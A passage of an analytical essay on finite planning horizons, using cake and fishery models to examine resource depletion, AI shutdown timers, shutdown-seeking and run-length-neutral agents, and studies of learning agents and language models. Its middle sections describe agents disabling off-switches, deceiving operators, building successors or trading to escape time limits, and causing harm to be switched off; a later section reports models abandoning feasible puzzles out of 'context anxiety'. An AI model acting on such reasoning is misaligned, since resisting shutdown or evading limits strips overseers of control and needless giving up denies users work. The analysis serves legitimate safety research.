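The same plan can also be best for a planner with a quite different view of justice, one who cares only about the worst-off generation that ever lives. Llavador and colleagues call this view Rawlsian, although Rawls himself did not apply it between generations. On the best plan for a cake, portions never rise over time, so the worst-off generation is always the last one. Generation t is the last with probability h(1 − h)ᵗ⁻¹, which is h times its weight in the sum above. Multiplying every weight by h doesn't change which plan is best, so this planner also eats a tenth of the remainder.

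### When something always remains

Whether an uncertain end keeps the cake from running out depends on two conditions. The first is how marginal utility behaves near zero. Llavador and colleagues prove that if marginal utility grows without limit as a portion shrinks to zero, as it does for the logarithm, the best plan, if there is one, leaves something for every generation. If marginal utility at zero is finite, the planner finishes the cake by some definite date. For example, if h is again 0.1 but the eater's utility is log(1 + c), her marginal utility at zero is 1. She then eats 12.5 units on the first day and finishes the cake on day 25, accepting a roughly 7% chance that there will be a day 26 with nothing left to eat.

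The other condition is that there must be no last *possible* date. Suppose the end is equally likely to come after any of the first ten days. The eater with logarithmic utility takes 18.2 units on the first day and a little less each day until the tenth, when it takes the last 1.8 units.

In the fishery where utility equals the catch, the crash comes earlier if the end date is uncertain but has a known limit. If fishing is equally likely to end after any of ten years, the chance of another season falls every year. In year five it is five in six, so a fish left in the water is worth 1.25 × 5/6, or 1.04 fish caught now. In year six it is worth exactly one fish caught now. By year seven it is worth less, so the fleet takes everything, three years earlier than if it knew it could fish for all ten years.

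If the chance of the end coming is the same every year, the threshold of 0.8 for β corresponds to a yearly risk of one in five. When the risk is lower than that, the fleet leaves 80 units in the water whenever the end comes, but when it is higher, the fleet catches all the fish at once.

### The assumed chance sets the pace

The cake keeps shrinking under any constant yearly chance of the end above zero, and a higher chance makes it shrink faster. Llavador and colleagues argue that a discount factor based on extinction should be very close to 1, because the yearly risk is presumably very small. They accept the yearly factor of 0.999 used in Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics and criticize William Nordhaus's 0.985 as too low. With logarithmic utility, the cake shrinks much faster at 0.985 than at 0.999.

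| Chance of ending each year | Units left after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Years until half is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.9 | 0.5 | 0.003 | 7 |
| 1.5% (factor of 0.985) | 86.0 | 47.0 | 22.1 | 46 |
| 0.1% (factor of 0.999) | 99.0 | 95.1 | 90.5 | 693 |

The rate of consumption also depends on the shape of the utility function. At h = 0.1, an eater with square-root utility takes 19% of the remaining cake each period, and one with utility −1/c takes 5%.

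A planner who overestimates the yearly chance of the end uses up the cake early if the future turns out to be long, while one who underestimates it may leave much of the cake uneaten. If the true chance is 10% a year and the planner assumes 0.1%, people eat on average only 1 of the 100 units before the end. A planner who considers the two figures equally likely should start much closer to the plan for 0.1%. With logarithmic utility, she allots 0.2 units to the first year, compared with 0.1 if she were sure of the low figure and 10 if she were sure of the high one. The low figure has more influence because it accounts for nearly all the years she expects people to live through.

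The assumed yearly chance of ending, h, also determines whether slow investments are worthwhile. The wood that takes 1 unit to plant and yields 20 units of timber after sixty years is worth planting only if h is below about 0.049. A planner who assumes h = 0.01 plants it at once, while one who assumes h = 0.1 never plants it.

In all these figures, h is fixed, whatever the planner does. Llavador and colleagues also assume this, but acknowledge that in cases such as climate change, policy may itself alter the chance of survival. If a planner can lower h by leaving a resource alone, they have a reason to conserve it that the formula omits. An AI agent that can lower its own chance of being switched off has a similar reason to do so, and such behavior is one of the dangers that a fixed end date is meant to limit.

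## Keeping the end date as a safety limit

Some AI safety researchers want to keep the zero weight on outcomes after the horizon, because an agent with no reason to save anything for later also has little reason to gain power for later. Economists and control engineers treat the zero weight as a fault.

The shutdown problem is how to build a competent agent that lets people switch it off. A robot can't fold laundry once it is off, so almost any task gives it some reason to stay on. Suppose a robot gets one unit of reward for each day of folding, and its objective covers the next million years. If it spends a day disabling its off-switch, it loses one unit. If that removes a risk p of immediate shutdown, its expected gain is about 365 million times p, so resisting raises its expected reward if p exceeds about one in 365 million. If the objective covers only ten minutes, a scheme that takes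 a day to produce any reward gains it nothing, however high the risk.

The same reasoning applies to deception. *Can time preferences make AI safe?*, a forum post whose author claims no expertise, considers an AI system that only answers questions. A plan to deceive people takes time to devise and more time to work. If the system's utility drops to zero before the plan works, the plan is useless to it. The system might even reveal the plan to its operators in exchange for an immediate reward.

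Philosophers disagree about how great the danger is. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have other goals that conflict with staying on, such as respecting human preferences, and that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would do harm. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes a well-known argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues that most goals favour avoiding shutdown. Among other objections, the paper argues that feasible technical solutions could remove the threat.

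### A shutdown timer

If outcomes after the time limit have zero weight, an agent that reaches the limit has no reason to prefer one action to another and may keep running. A shutdown timer therefore adds a penalty for still running when time is up.

Suppose the total task reward lies between 0 and B, and the penalty is K·B, with K above 1. If the agent has a way to shut down for certain, it can get at least 0 by using it. A plan that leaves a probability q of still running gets at most B − qKB. The best plan can't get less than 0, so

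q ≤ 1/K.

With K = 100, an agent that follows the best plan has at most a 1% chance of running past the limit. To train such an agent, designers show it the time and use the same kind of Bellman equation as for the ten-day cake.

Because the limit is a fixed date, the agent is time-consistent and has no reason to rewrite its objective later. It also gains nothing by stopping its own clock, since it would then run past the true limit and incur the penalty.

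But the timer doesn't help an operator who wants to stop the agent early. Suppose a laundry-folding robot has a limit of ten minutes. It has no reason to start taking over the world, because that would take at least a day. But if it could secure itself against shutdown in two minutes, it would lose only a fifth of its folding time. That is worth doing if it thinks there is a more than 20% chance that someone will otherwise switch it off before it has folded anything. A shorter limit makes resistance less attractive but doesn't rule it out. With a limit of one hour, the same two minutes are worth spending if the risk is above about 3%, and with a limit of one day, if it is above about 0.14%.

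### Ways around the limit

An agent with a short horizon can still work towards distant ends if others reward it for doing so. The laundry robot could build a second AI system that lasts for years and gathers resources, and promise those resources to anyone who helps it fold laundry now. A chain of short-lived agents could seek long-term power in the same way, each trading with the next. Defenders of the timer accept that it doesn't cancel reasons to seek long-term power that come from the task or from other agents. They claim only that it avoids adding a new one.

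Trade can also protect a resource. Suppose fish sell for 1 a unit and the fleet counts only money it receives by the end of year ten. If the fleet left 80 units in the water, a buyer with β = 0.9 and no horizon could catch 20 units a year from year eleven on. Those catches are worth 180 to the buyer in year ten, while the fleet would earn 80 from catching the fish itself. Both gain at any price between 80 and 180, and the fish survive. The payment works like a salvage reward, but the buyer chooses what the fleet must do to earn it. A buyer who wanted to control the bay could pay the fleet to sink its neighbours' boats.

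An agent could also get around the limit by building a successor. The penalty applies when the agent itself is still running, so it has no reason to put a time limit on a helper that it builds. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) give a general reply to such worries, arguing that an AI system that builds another has a reason to make it safe because, as with human designers, the new system might learn the wrong goal. This reply is weaker for an agent with a ten-minute limit, which needs its successor to behave for only ten minutes.

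The agent may also doubt that its shutdown will work. Suppose it sees a one-in-a-million chance of failure and could build a machine to guard against it. With K = 100, the machine is worth 0.01% of the task reward, or 0.06 seconds of folding. With K = 1,000,000, it is worth the whole task reward. Raising K to make shutdown more certain also gives the agent more reason to take extreme precautions.

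Defenders of the timer reply that with a moderate K the gain is too small to justify building anything. But an agent that finishes its work early has nothing else to do, so even a tiny gain may be worth pursuing. One suggested remedy is to have the agent use as little energy as possible once it has earned the full reward. That would also spare resources the task doesn't need, though the timer alone doesn't require the agent to save energy.

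Doubt about the time causes similar trouble. If the weight only drops to zero, an agent that is unsure whether time is up loses nothing by carrying on. With a penalty, it stops early. Suppose reward builds up evenly over ten minutes and K is 100. In the last minute, at most a tenth of B is left to earn, so the agent stops once it thinks the chance that the limit has passed is above about 0.1%. *Can time preferences make AI safe?* suggests putting a tamper-proof clock inside the machine, perhaps based on radioactive decay.

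All of this assumes that training produces an agent with the intended objective. A trained network might respect the end date in familiar situations but pursue a goal without one in unfamiliar ones. An agent that learns by imitating people may also copy their long-term plans.

### Shorter limits and emptier fisheries

A timer penalizes the agent for running too long but doesn't reward it for leaving fish in the water. In the fishery where utility equals the catch, an agent with a ten-year limit takes all the fish in its last year and shuts down on time. An agent with a one-year limit takes them all in the first year. Over ten years, the ten-year agent catches 280 units, while a series of ten one-year agents catches 100 because the last nine find no fish. Concern about power-seeking is a reason to set a short limit, but a long limit is better for a stock that regrows.

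People could pause the agent after each run, review its work and restart it with a new limit, but this doesn't solve the problem. The design works only if the agent doesn't plan for the next run. The setup therefore resembles a receding horizon, except that the agent carries out the last step of every plan. If training let rewards from later runs influence the agent's behavior in earlier ones, it would again have a reason to stay in operation.

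Defenders of the timer also concede that it suits only tasks that have their own time limit. An agent with enough power and running time to save the world would also have enough to take control of it. Control would probably help the agent with its task for the rest of the run, and the agent could do damage that people would find hard to repair after the timer stopped it.

### Agents that seek shutdown

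Goldstein and Robinson propose making shutdown the agent's only final goal. People would put barriers in its way and remove them when it completes useful tasks. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe and offer access in exchange for work. If the agent learned to hack, it would use that skill to open the safe and switch itself off, so the goal would also help people detect dangerous abilities.

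An agent whose goal is to make at least 1,000 paperclips can never be certain that it has succeeded. Even after making a million and reaching 99.999% confidence, it may keep spending resources to become more certain. Goldstein and Robinson call this entrenchment, and they warn that it could drain resources until the agent competes with humanity. An agent that succeeds in shutting down can't entrench afterwards. They think goals with a date, such as making the paperclips before 2024, may also be particularly resistant to entrenchment, unless the agent is unsure of the time.

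But before it shuts down, the agent has no reason to spare anything. Suppose people will let it press the button once it has delivered 100 units of fish. It could deliver 20 units a year for five years and leave the stock intact, but the quickest and surest route is to catch all 100 in the first season. An earlier design from 2016 has the same urgency. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes it as an agent that will shut down immediately if it can.

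People could require the agent to leave 80 units of fish before they open the safe. The fish would then survive because of a terminal constraint, which would have the same weaknesses as other terminal constraints.

If people switch off agents that misbehave, an agent that wants to be switched off may have a reason to do damage. Goldstein and Robinson give the example of a system that should draw cute animals but produces disturbing images so that its users will turn it off. They suggest a slow shutdown, which leaves the agent running with too little computing power to manipulate anyone. They also acknowledge that an agent with access to a bomb might kill many people while destroying itself, and that one that regarded every copy of itself as the same agent might try to destroy the whole world. They consider these risks manageable, partly because designers can correct the environment after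 a failure and try again, but this works only if the failure leaves enough intact for a second attempt.

### Agents with no preference about run length

A timer makes an agent avoid running too long, and a shutdown goal makes it seek an early end. A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad sets out, shows why it is hard to build an agent that does neither. Under several assumptions about consistent choice, an agent that prefers what happens if the shutdown button is not pressed will prevent people from pressing it, and an agent that prefers what happens if it is pressed will press it. Only an agent with no preference between the two leaves the button alone. If the agent can rank every pair of outcomes, even the slightest improvement to one of the two will make it prefer that one.

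Thornley, Roman and colleagues therefore train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length (*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, 2024). Such an agent prefers a long run with six coins to a long run with five. But it has no preference between a short run with one coin and a long run with five, and raising the five to six doesn't change that.

To train this, designers lower the reward when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices. Its best policy is then to choose the length at random. They measure its neutrality as

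−Σ p(l)·log₂ p(l),

where p(l) is the probability of a run of length l. With two possible lengths, this is highest, at 1, when each has a probability of one half. They measure usefulness separately, by comparing the coins the agent collects with the most it could collect in a run of that length. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method from simple gridworlds to language models.

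In practice, an agent can usually make some run lengths more likely but can't choose one outright. Under further assumptions, an agent trained in this way acts as if nothing it does can change those probabilities. It won't give up anything to prevent a shutdown, but it can still invest. Suppose it can take 1 unit now, or take nothing now and receive 3 later if it is still running. If it gives short and long runs equal weight, it invests, because half of 3 is more than 1.

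Thorstad objects that this indifference loses benefits, because longer runs are often better for everyone. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers ten. A neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent extends every run and collects 10. Raising the ten to a thousand wouldn't make the neutral agent choose the long run more often. Cullen and colleagues recognize that their measure of usefulness differs from the number of coins.

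How much a neutral agent leaves in the fishery depends on the weights its designers give to runs of different lengths. With equal weights on one to ten years, it plans like the fleet with ten equally likely end dates and takes all the fish in year seven. If the weights match a constant 10% chance of ending each year, it leaves 80 units whenever people shut it down. That is better for the fish than a timer or a shutdown goal, but the agent leaves them only so that it can catch more later, and it would still deplete a resource that doesn't regrow, such as a cake.

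Indifference to shutdown also removes a deterrent. Suppose the fleet could catch two extra units in a protected nursery, and the regulator would shut down any agent found fishing there. An ordinary agent might stay away to keep its catch of 20 a year. A neutral agent treats its chance of shutdown as fixed, so it takes the two units, though a fine would deter it. Defenders reply that people can shut the agent down without resistance and retrain it to avoid nurseries. That corrects the agent, but the nursery may take years to recover.

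Unlike Krakovna's reward for keeping later tasks possible, none of these three designs gives the agent any credit for what remains when it stops.

### Small tasks and small budgets

The best defense of the cutoff is that an agent with one should be given a small task and a small budget, not control of a fishery, while people or institutions without a cutoff hold the reserves. A public agency might run a planning agent for a few days, let it assign narrower jobs to agents that run for minutes, and then decide whether to run it again. Nobody would then rely on an agent to plan for what happens after its own cutoff.

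With a catch limit of 20 units, the one-year agent that would have taken all 100 takes 20 and leaves 80. Requiring a final stock of 80 has the same effect. But if disease has cut the stock to 70, the limit still allows a catch of 20, while the requirement allows none.

In the fishery, a yearly catch budget of b units is sustainable only if the stock is at least 5b before fishing. A stock of 5b falls to 4b after the catch, then grows by a quarter, back to 5b. The next table shows what happens if all the agents together use the same budget every year.

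| Total budget per year | Fish run out, starting from 100 units | Fish run out, starting from 70 units |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Never | Never |
| 15 | Never | Year 13 |
| 20 | Never | Year 6 |
| 21 | Year 14 | Year 5 |
| 25 | Year 8 | Year 4 |

A budget of 20 is sustainable only if nothing goes wrong, while a budget of 10 remains sustainable even after a loss of up to half the stock. Someone can also count the fish each season and cap the budget at a fifth of the stock. The limit applies to the agents' combined budget, so a thousand agents with 0.02 units each do as much damage as one agent with 20.

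Any fixed daily budget eventually uses up the cake. Budgets stop any single agent from eating the whole cake, but whoever sets them still has to decide how fast to use it up.

The argument also fails if an agent can do more damage than its budget would cover, just as a cheap match can burn down a forest. The budget therefore has to limit both what the agent may spend and the worst loss it could cause with its tools and access, and the reserves must be able to absorb that loss. This rules out the largest tasks, because the powers an agent needs to complete them would also let it cause a loss that nobody could repair.

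The reserves must also be out of reach. If the laundry robot could break into a store of spare parts in two minutes, it would have eight of its ten minutes left to fold. It would fold more laundry by breaking in if the parts let it work more than 25% faster. A lock that takes over ten minutes to break removes this incentive, but only for agents with a limit of ten minutes or less.

Finally, the people who hold the reserves have to ask for the slow investments. An agent with a one-year limit that is rewarded for catching fish will never build the hatchery. It will build one if they reward it for finishing a hatchery by the end of the year, but they have to know that the hatchery is worth building.

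## Whether real planners and trained agents run resources down

The fleet in the small fishery knows how fast the fish grow, knows when its plan ends and never makes a mistake. Real managers, civil servants and trained programs meet few of these conditions. Some still use up a resource as a deadline approaches. Others leave it alone, sometimes because they value what comes later and sometimes only because they can't see the deadline.

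### Halibut in the Gulf of Alaska

An exact optimizer working from real data does what the theory predicts. Ermon and colleagues fitted their model to records from 1975 to 2007 for one large area of the Pacific halibut fishery. The United States and Canada created a commission to manage this fishery after scientists reported a sharp decline in the stock, and the commission sets the fleet's annual catch limit.

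In the model, if s million pounds of halibut remain after fishing, next year's stock is

0.85·s + w·0.543·s/(1 + s/196.4).

The first term is the fish that survive natural causes of death. The second is the new fish, whose number grows more slowly as the water gets crowded. The factor w, which stands for weather and other luck, lies between 0.89 and 1.06. Ermon and colleagues look for the plan that does best if w always takes its worst value, without assigning probabilities to the values. Halibut sell for $4.30 a pound, and each pound costs more to catch as the stock shrinks. There is also a fixed cost of $5 million in any year with fishing. The discount rate is 5%, and nothing counts after year 33.

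The best plan closes the fishery in some years, because making a few large catches saves on the yearly cost of $5 million. In the first year, the fleet fishes only if the stock is above 176.75 million pounds, then fishes it down to 133 million. In the last year, it makes one large catch and stops only when another pound would cost more to catch than it sells for, which with these cost figures happens when about 70 million pounds are left. If w is 1, a stock of 133 million pounds takes two years to grow back past 176.75 million, while a stock of 70 million takes six.

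Ermon and colleagues call the last catch an "artifact" of the finite horizon. When they tested a receding horizon, making a new 33-year plan every year, the large final catch disappeared but the periodic closures remained. The table compares four policies that start with 91 million pounds, assuming the worst luck throughout.

| Policy | Discounted revenue after costs ($ million) | Shortfall ($ million) |
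|---|---|---|
| Best 33-year plan | 905 | – |
| New 33-year plan every year | 874 | 32 |
| Historical catch rates | 707 | 198 |
| Fixed 12.8% of the stock every year | 652 | 253 |

Replanning seems to cost $32 million, or 3.5%, but the score doesn't count the value of fish left in the water after year 33. Fishing the stock down from 133 to 70 million pounds in that year would bring in about $150 million after costs, or $30 million once discounted, so most of the apparent loss may be the value of halibut that were not caught.

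Ermon and colleagues say the last catch hardly affects the comparison with the historical policies because it makes up less than 8% of the best plan's revenue. But that revenue is discounted, so a dollar earned in year 33 counts as only about 20 cents, and a catch that adds little to the total can still take a large part of the stock.

In practice, the commission traditionally aimed to take a fixed share of the stock each year, and it had no last year to plan for. The study shows that the end effect still appears in a plan with realistic growth and costs, but nobody carried out that plan.

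### A trained agent that cannot see the date

A program that learned by trial and error did not empty its fishery. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to set the yearly quota in a simulated fishery with random growth. The network had no model of that growth. Each year it received the size of the stock, chose a quota and earned a reward for the catch. The objective counted rewards only until the end of an episode, yet the network left slightly more fish than the best policy would have. Over 100 simulations, its total reward was indistinguishable from that of the best policy.

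The agent observed the size of the stock but not the date, so its policy had to set the same quota for the same stock in the first year and the last. It could not save a large harvest for the end. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues' benchmark policy has the same limitation, because it fishes the stock down to one constant level every year. A plan that followed the benchmark until the final year and then took all the remaining fish would have caught more than either policy.

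The small fishery shows when hiding the date protects the stock. Suppose the fleet must follow one rule every year, which is to leave s units in the water. For any s up to 80, its total catch over T years is

100 − s + (T − 1)·s/4.

If T is 10, the total catch is highest at s = 80, so the fleet catches 20 units a year and leaves 80 at the end. It catches a total of 200 units, compared with 280 for a fleet that knows the date. But if T is 4, the total is highest at s = 0, so the fleet takes everything in the first year, while a fleet that knew the date would wait until the fourth. Hiding the date therefore protects this stock only if episodes last more than five years, and makes the crash come sooner if they are shorter.

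A fleet could also get around the rule by using the stock level to track the year. It could let the stock fall slightly each year and take everything once the stock reached the tenth level. With random growth, as in the simulation by Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, the stock level no longer reliably shows which year it is.

Their agent's quotas were too low mainly at large stock sizes, which the simulations rarely reached. It had little practice with stocks that large, so the extra fish it left aren't evidence of caution either. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues also compared its quotas with historical catches of Argentine hake, whose stock declined markedly between 1986 and 2014. The agent would have set lower quotas throughout and eventually closed the fishery. They point out that nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered.

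In a second task, an ecosystem slowly approached a point of sudden collapse, and the agent could pay to protect it. At first the agent spent more than a simple policy that exactly offset the yearly damage, so it earned less. It overtook that policy after about 200 steps. If the episodes had ended before then, the agent would not have recovered the extra spending, as with the fleet's hatchery in year seven.

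### A real end and an interrupted episode

The designer of a learning agent also decides whether the last step of a training episode counts as the end of the task. Engineers usually stop an episode after a fixed number of steps and start a new one. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two cases. The limit may be part of the task, as when a robot has one minute to travel as far as it can. Or the task may go on indefinitely, and the engineers interrupt it only to give the agent more varied practice.

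Many agents learn by estimating the value v of each state. After a step that earns a reward r and leads to state s′, the agent moves its estimate for the previous state towards

r + β·v(s′).

At a real end, the agent can earn nothing more, so the second term is zero, like V₀ in the cake problem, and the target is just r. At an interruption, Pardo and colleagues keep the second term because the agent could have earned more if the engineers had let it continue, so the agent learns its own terminal value.

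In the small fishery with β = 0.9, suppose there are 100 units of fish at the last step of an episode. If fishing really ends there, taking all the fish earns 100 and taking 20 earns 20. If the episode is only interrupted, taking all the fish still earns 100, but taking 20 is worth 20 + 0.9 × 200 = 200, because a full fishery is worth 200 to a fleet with no end date. Omitting the 0.9 × 200 term at an interruption is enough to make a fleet that would otherwise fish forever take all the fish. Pardo and colleagues describe this omission as a common mistake.

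If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. The simplest example in "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" has two states. In the first state, the agent can stay and receive nothing, or jump to the second state and receive a reward of 1. The second state is a trap where every further step gives a reward of -1. An agent that knows the time left can learn to wait until the last step and then jump, while an agent that doesn't know does best by never jumping. The last-year harvest has the same structure, because the damage comes only after the final step.

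The experiments included a simulated one-legged robot that earned rewards for hopping forward. With a clock and a limit of 300 steps, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. Without a clock, it did not learn this jump. When Pardo and colleagues instead treated the limit as an interruption, the robot learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours, although its training episodes lasted only a few hundred steps.

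The robot is the clearest case here of a trained agent that sacrifices its later condition because of a known end. It had no competitors, so free-riding (taking a benefit and leaving the burden to others) cannot explain the jump.

An agent near its end may also gamble with other people's losses. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, give the example of an AI assistant with one answer left to give and a user with 10 points of patience. The assistant can choose between two main options:

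- A moderate answer gains 10 points with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for an average gain of 7.
- A very detailed answer gains 10 points with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, for an average gain of 4.5.

The conversation stops when the user's patience reaches zero, so the assistant never counts a loss of more than 10 points. It values the moderate answer at 8 and the detailed one at 9, so it gives the detailed answer. If that goes wrong, the user bears the other 90 points of the loss. With these numbers, the assistant prefers the moderate answer only when the user has more than 50 points of patience. The example is a calculation about a perfect optimizer, not an observation of a deployed system, but it shows that an end effect can be added risk as well as a larger harvest.

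### Budgets that expire

Many government agencies lose whatever money they haven't spent by the end of the fiscal year. This rule puts a short horizon on the money, even though the officials spending it usually stay in their jobs after that date.

In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2013), Liebman and Mahoney found that US federal agencies spend much more on purchases at the end of the year, while the quality of what they buy falls. Year-end projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to score below the central value on quality.

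Suppose an agency has $1 million left in the last week of its budget year. It can buy software worth $300,000 to the public now, or pay for repairs worth $1.2 million next year. If the money expires, the agency buys the software, because $300,000 is better than nothing. If it can keep the money, it waits for the repairs. An agency that can't predict the year's emergencies has good reason to hold money back until late, so it may have a lot left to spend in that last week.

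Liebman and Mahoney used a model of agency spending to estimate that letting agencies roll unspent money over into the next year would raise welfare by up to 13%. Policies between no rollover and full rollover achieved a large part of this gain. The example suggests why, since an agency that could keep only half of its leftover money could still buy repairs worth $600,000, twice as much as the software. Waiting would be better as long as the agency could keep more than a quarter.

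One federal agency could already roll over its unspent money for information technology. Its spending on such projects didn't spike at the end of the year, and their quality didn't drop. Taxpayers bear the cost of waste in every agency, so an agency that spends carelessly because the money isn't its own should do so whether or not the money expires. The difference therefore suggests that the expiry date, rather than this kind of free-riding, causes the year-end pattern in other agencies, although a single agency may differ from the rest in other ways too.

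### People who will not see the next generation

An official can benefit from money saved for next year. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested what people do when only strangers can benefit from what they leave. In its intergenerational goods game, each generation is five people who share a pool of 100 units and can each take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next five people. If they take more, it stays empty for everyone who follows. After each generation, there is an 80% chance of another.

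Each person can take at most 20 units, so nobody can reduce what others in the same generation are able to take. A person who cares only about her own payoff takes 20 whatever the others do, because she gains nothing from the next generation's pool. The horizon alone is therefore enough reason for her to use up the pool, even without rivalry within the group.

Most people did not behave this way. In the first experiment, 68% took no more than 10 units, their fair share of the sustainable total, but the pools still collapsed. Of the 18 games that continued to a second generation, only four still had a full pool. That number fell to two in the third generation and zero in the fourth.

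Hauser and colleagues then let each generation vote. Each person proposed an amount, and all five received the median proposal. All 20 pools in this experiment lasted through every generation. The share of people who proposed 10 units or fewer rose to 88%.

By a rough calculation, the voting rule accounts for most of the improvement, and people's greater willingness to hold back accounts for the rest. If each person independently holds back with probability 0.68, all five do so in only 15% of generations, but at least three do so in 81%. When at least three hold back, the median is 10 or less and the pool survives. Raising the probability to 0.88 increases that 81% to about 99%. Hauser and colleagues' explanation for the greater willingness is that some people want to save for later generations but fear that others will make their effort useless, and a binding vote removes that fear.

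Voting worked less well when it bound only three of the five. In simulations based on the participants' decisions, 1.5% of pools survived for 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84% under a full one. Full voting still worked fairly well under harder conditions. Lowering the chance of another generation by ten percentage points reduced a pool's chance of survival by about 5 points, and lowering the sustainable catch by ten units reduced it by about 15 points.

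In this game, a minority of people with no stake in the future used everything up, and without a binding rule that minority was large enough to destroy the resource. Voting cannot protect a pool from five finite-horizon optimizers, because they would all vote for 20 units.

### Language models with a limited budget

A language model's context window is a budget that limits how many tokens, or pieces of text, it can work with at once. If nothing counts after the task, unused tokens have no value, so a finite-horizon optimizer would keep using them as long as they improved the answer, but some models stop early.

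Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The hardest version, with 12 disks, takes 4,095 moves. All the puzzles fitted within the models' token limits, but the models often gave up, saying the solution would be too long. Igbinedion and colleagues call this "context anxiety", a name that need not imply any feeling. It accounted for 73% of the failures of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66% of those of DeepSeek R1, but only 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

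Poor estimates seem to be part of the cause. After each attempt, Igbinedion and colleagues asked the model how many tokens it had needed. Models that had expressed such worries overestimated the number by 24%, while the others underestimated it by 19%. Further training on solutions without these worries cut the behaviour by more than half, so it does not come from a fixed limit on what the models can do.

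Newer models may also save space before they need to. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) examines models that can compact their context, or shorten earlier material to make room. When instructed to consider compacting only at 85% of the budget, most waited until close to that point. Without the instruction, the Chinese model Kimi first compacted at a median of 29% of a 128,000-token budget, down from about 84% with it. Anthropic's Opus almost never compacted with the instruction but did so at a median of 16% without it. One explanation is that many developers train their models to keep the context short.

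*Context Language Models* (2026) finds that models are poor at estimating how much of a long context they have used. Giving them the token count partway through the text improves their estimates, and it helps more when the count appears closer to where they make the estimate.

A model that compacts its context continues with the task, so a full context is not the same as an end date. These results matter because an agent can respond only to the end date it believes in. If the fleet mistook year seven for year ten, it would take all the fish three years early.

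### Language models that share a fishery

Many tests of language models on shared resources build on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. In its fishery, five agents share a lake holding 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to 100 tons. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) recounts that most groups of agents failed to preserve the resource.

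This failure alone does not show an end effect, because an agent that expects the others to take the fish has a reason to take them first, even if fishing will go on forever. Conversation can help with that problem. In one exchange in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), after an agent had caught 20 tons in the first month, the group agreed on a limit of 10 tons each, which would leave 50 tons to double.

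Researchers can separate poor planning from free-riding by giving one agent most of the control. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) includes a game in which one agent, the king, can take as much as it likes. In the first-round examples, a king run by GPT-4o-mini took $72 of the $78 available after comparing payoffs round by round. Kings run by GPT-4o and o3 considered how the pool regrows and left it intact. These are single examples, but they suggest that some models deplete a resource because they plan badly, even when they have little to fear from other agents.

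*Draining the Energy Commons* compares a group of agents with two calculated benchmarks, which helps to show whether the group failed to cooperate or gave the future too little weight. The first is the plan of a single manager acting for the whole group, which shows whether the group could have sustained the resource. The second is open access, where each agent acts for itself, and it shows how an agent's use of the resource changes with the weight it gives to later periods.

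Better coordination can raise a group's catch without removing the end effect. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), each agent works out a division of labour from its role and the scene that all the agents can see, without exchanging messages. In GovSim, this method achieved a total gain of 400, compared with 207 for a method in which each agent predicts what the others will do. A perfectly coordinated group would act like a single optimizer. It would have no reason to overfish in the early rounds, or to leave any fish at the end of the last round if it knew which round that was.

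Some tests would not count a crash in the last round as a failure. In the common-pool game in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), total welfare is highest if all the agents hold back until the last round and then take everything. An evaluation that scores agents by this total has the same horizon as the agents, so it gives no credit for resources left after the last round.

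### An experiment with and without an announced end

To find out whether an announced end date leads language models to use up a resource, researchers would have to compare agents that know the date with agents that don't. Three experiments from 2026 vary this information, but in games without a stock that the agents can run down:

- *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) has four players put tokens into a shared pot. One version announces ten rounds, and in the other each round has an 80% chance of leading to another.
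- *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) also uses contributions to a shared pool. It compares ten announced rounds with a game that agents expect to continue indefinitely.
- *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) lets two agents attack each other or do nothing, with either ten announced periods or an unknown end.

An announced end can change how players behave in these games because the others will have no later chance to reward or punish them. The fleet takes the last fish even when it is alone, so its reason is different. No published experiment appears to vary whether language-model agents know the end date when they are using a resource they can deplete.

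The small fishery would make a suitable test. A single agent would manage it, so that no one else could take the fish. In half of the runs, the agent would learn at the start that fishing ends after year ten. In the other half, it would learn only that each year has a 5% chance of being the last. An optimizer that maximizes its catch would take 100 units in year ten in the first case. In the second, it would still take 20, because a fish left in the water is worth 1.25 × 0.95, or about 1.19, fish caught now. Researchers could compare the catches in year ten, which about 63% of the runs with an uncertain end would reach. The token game's 80% chance of continuing would not work here, because the fleet would only break even by leaving fish.

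Repeating the test with five agents would show how much free-riding adds to the depletion. A further version could keep the score the same but mention in the instructions that another fleet will use the bay from year eleven on. If the agents then left more fish, they would be acting like the majority in the game by Hauser and colleagues.

Researchers would also have to check that agents respond to the incentives at all. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), language models played a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Two models kept contributing after the outcome was settled. An agent that leaves 80 units in year ten might likewise be repeating its earlier choices instead of protecting the fish.

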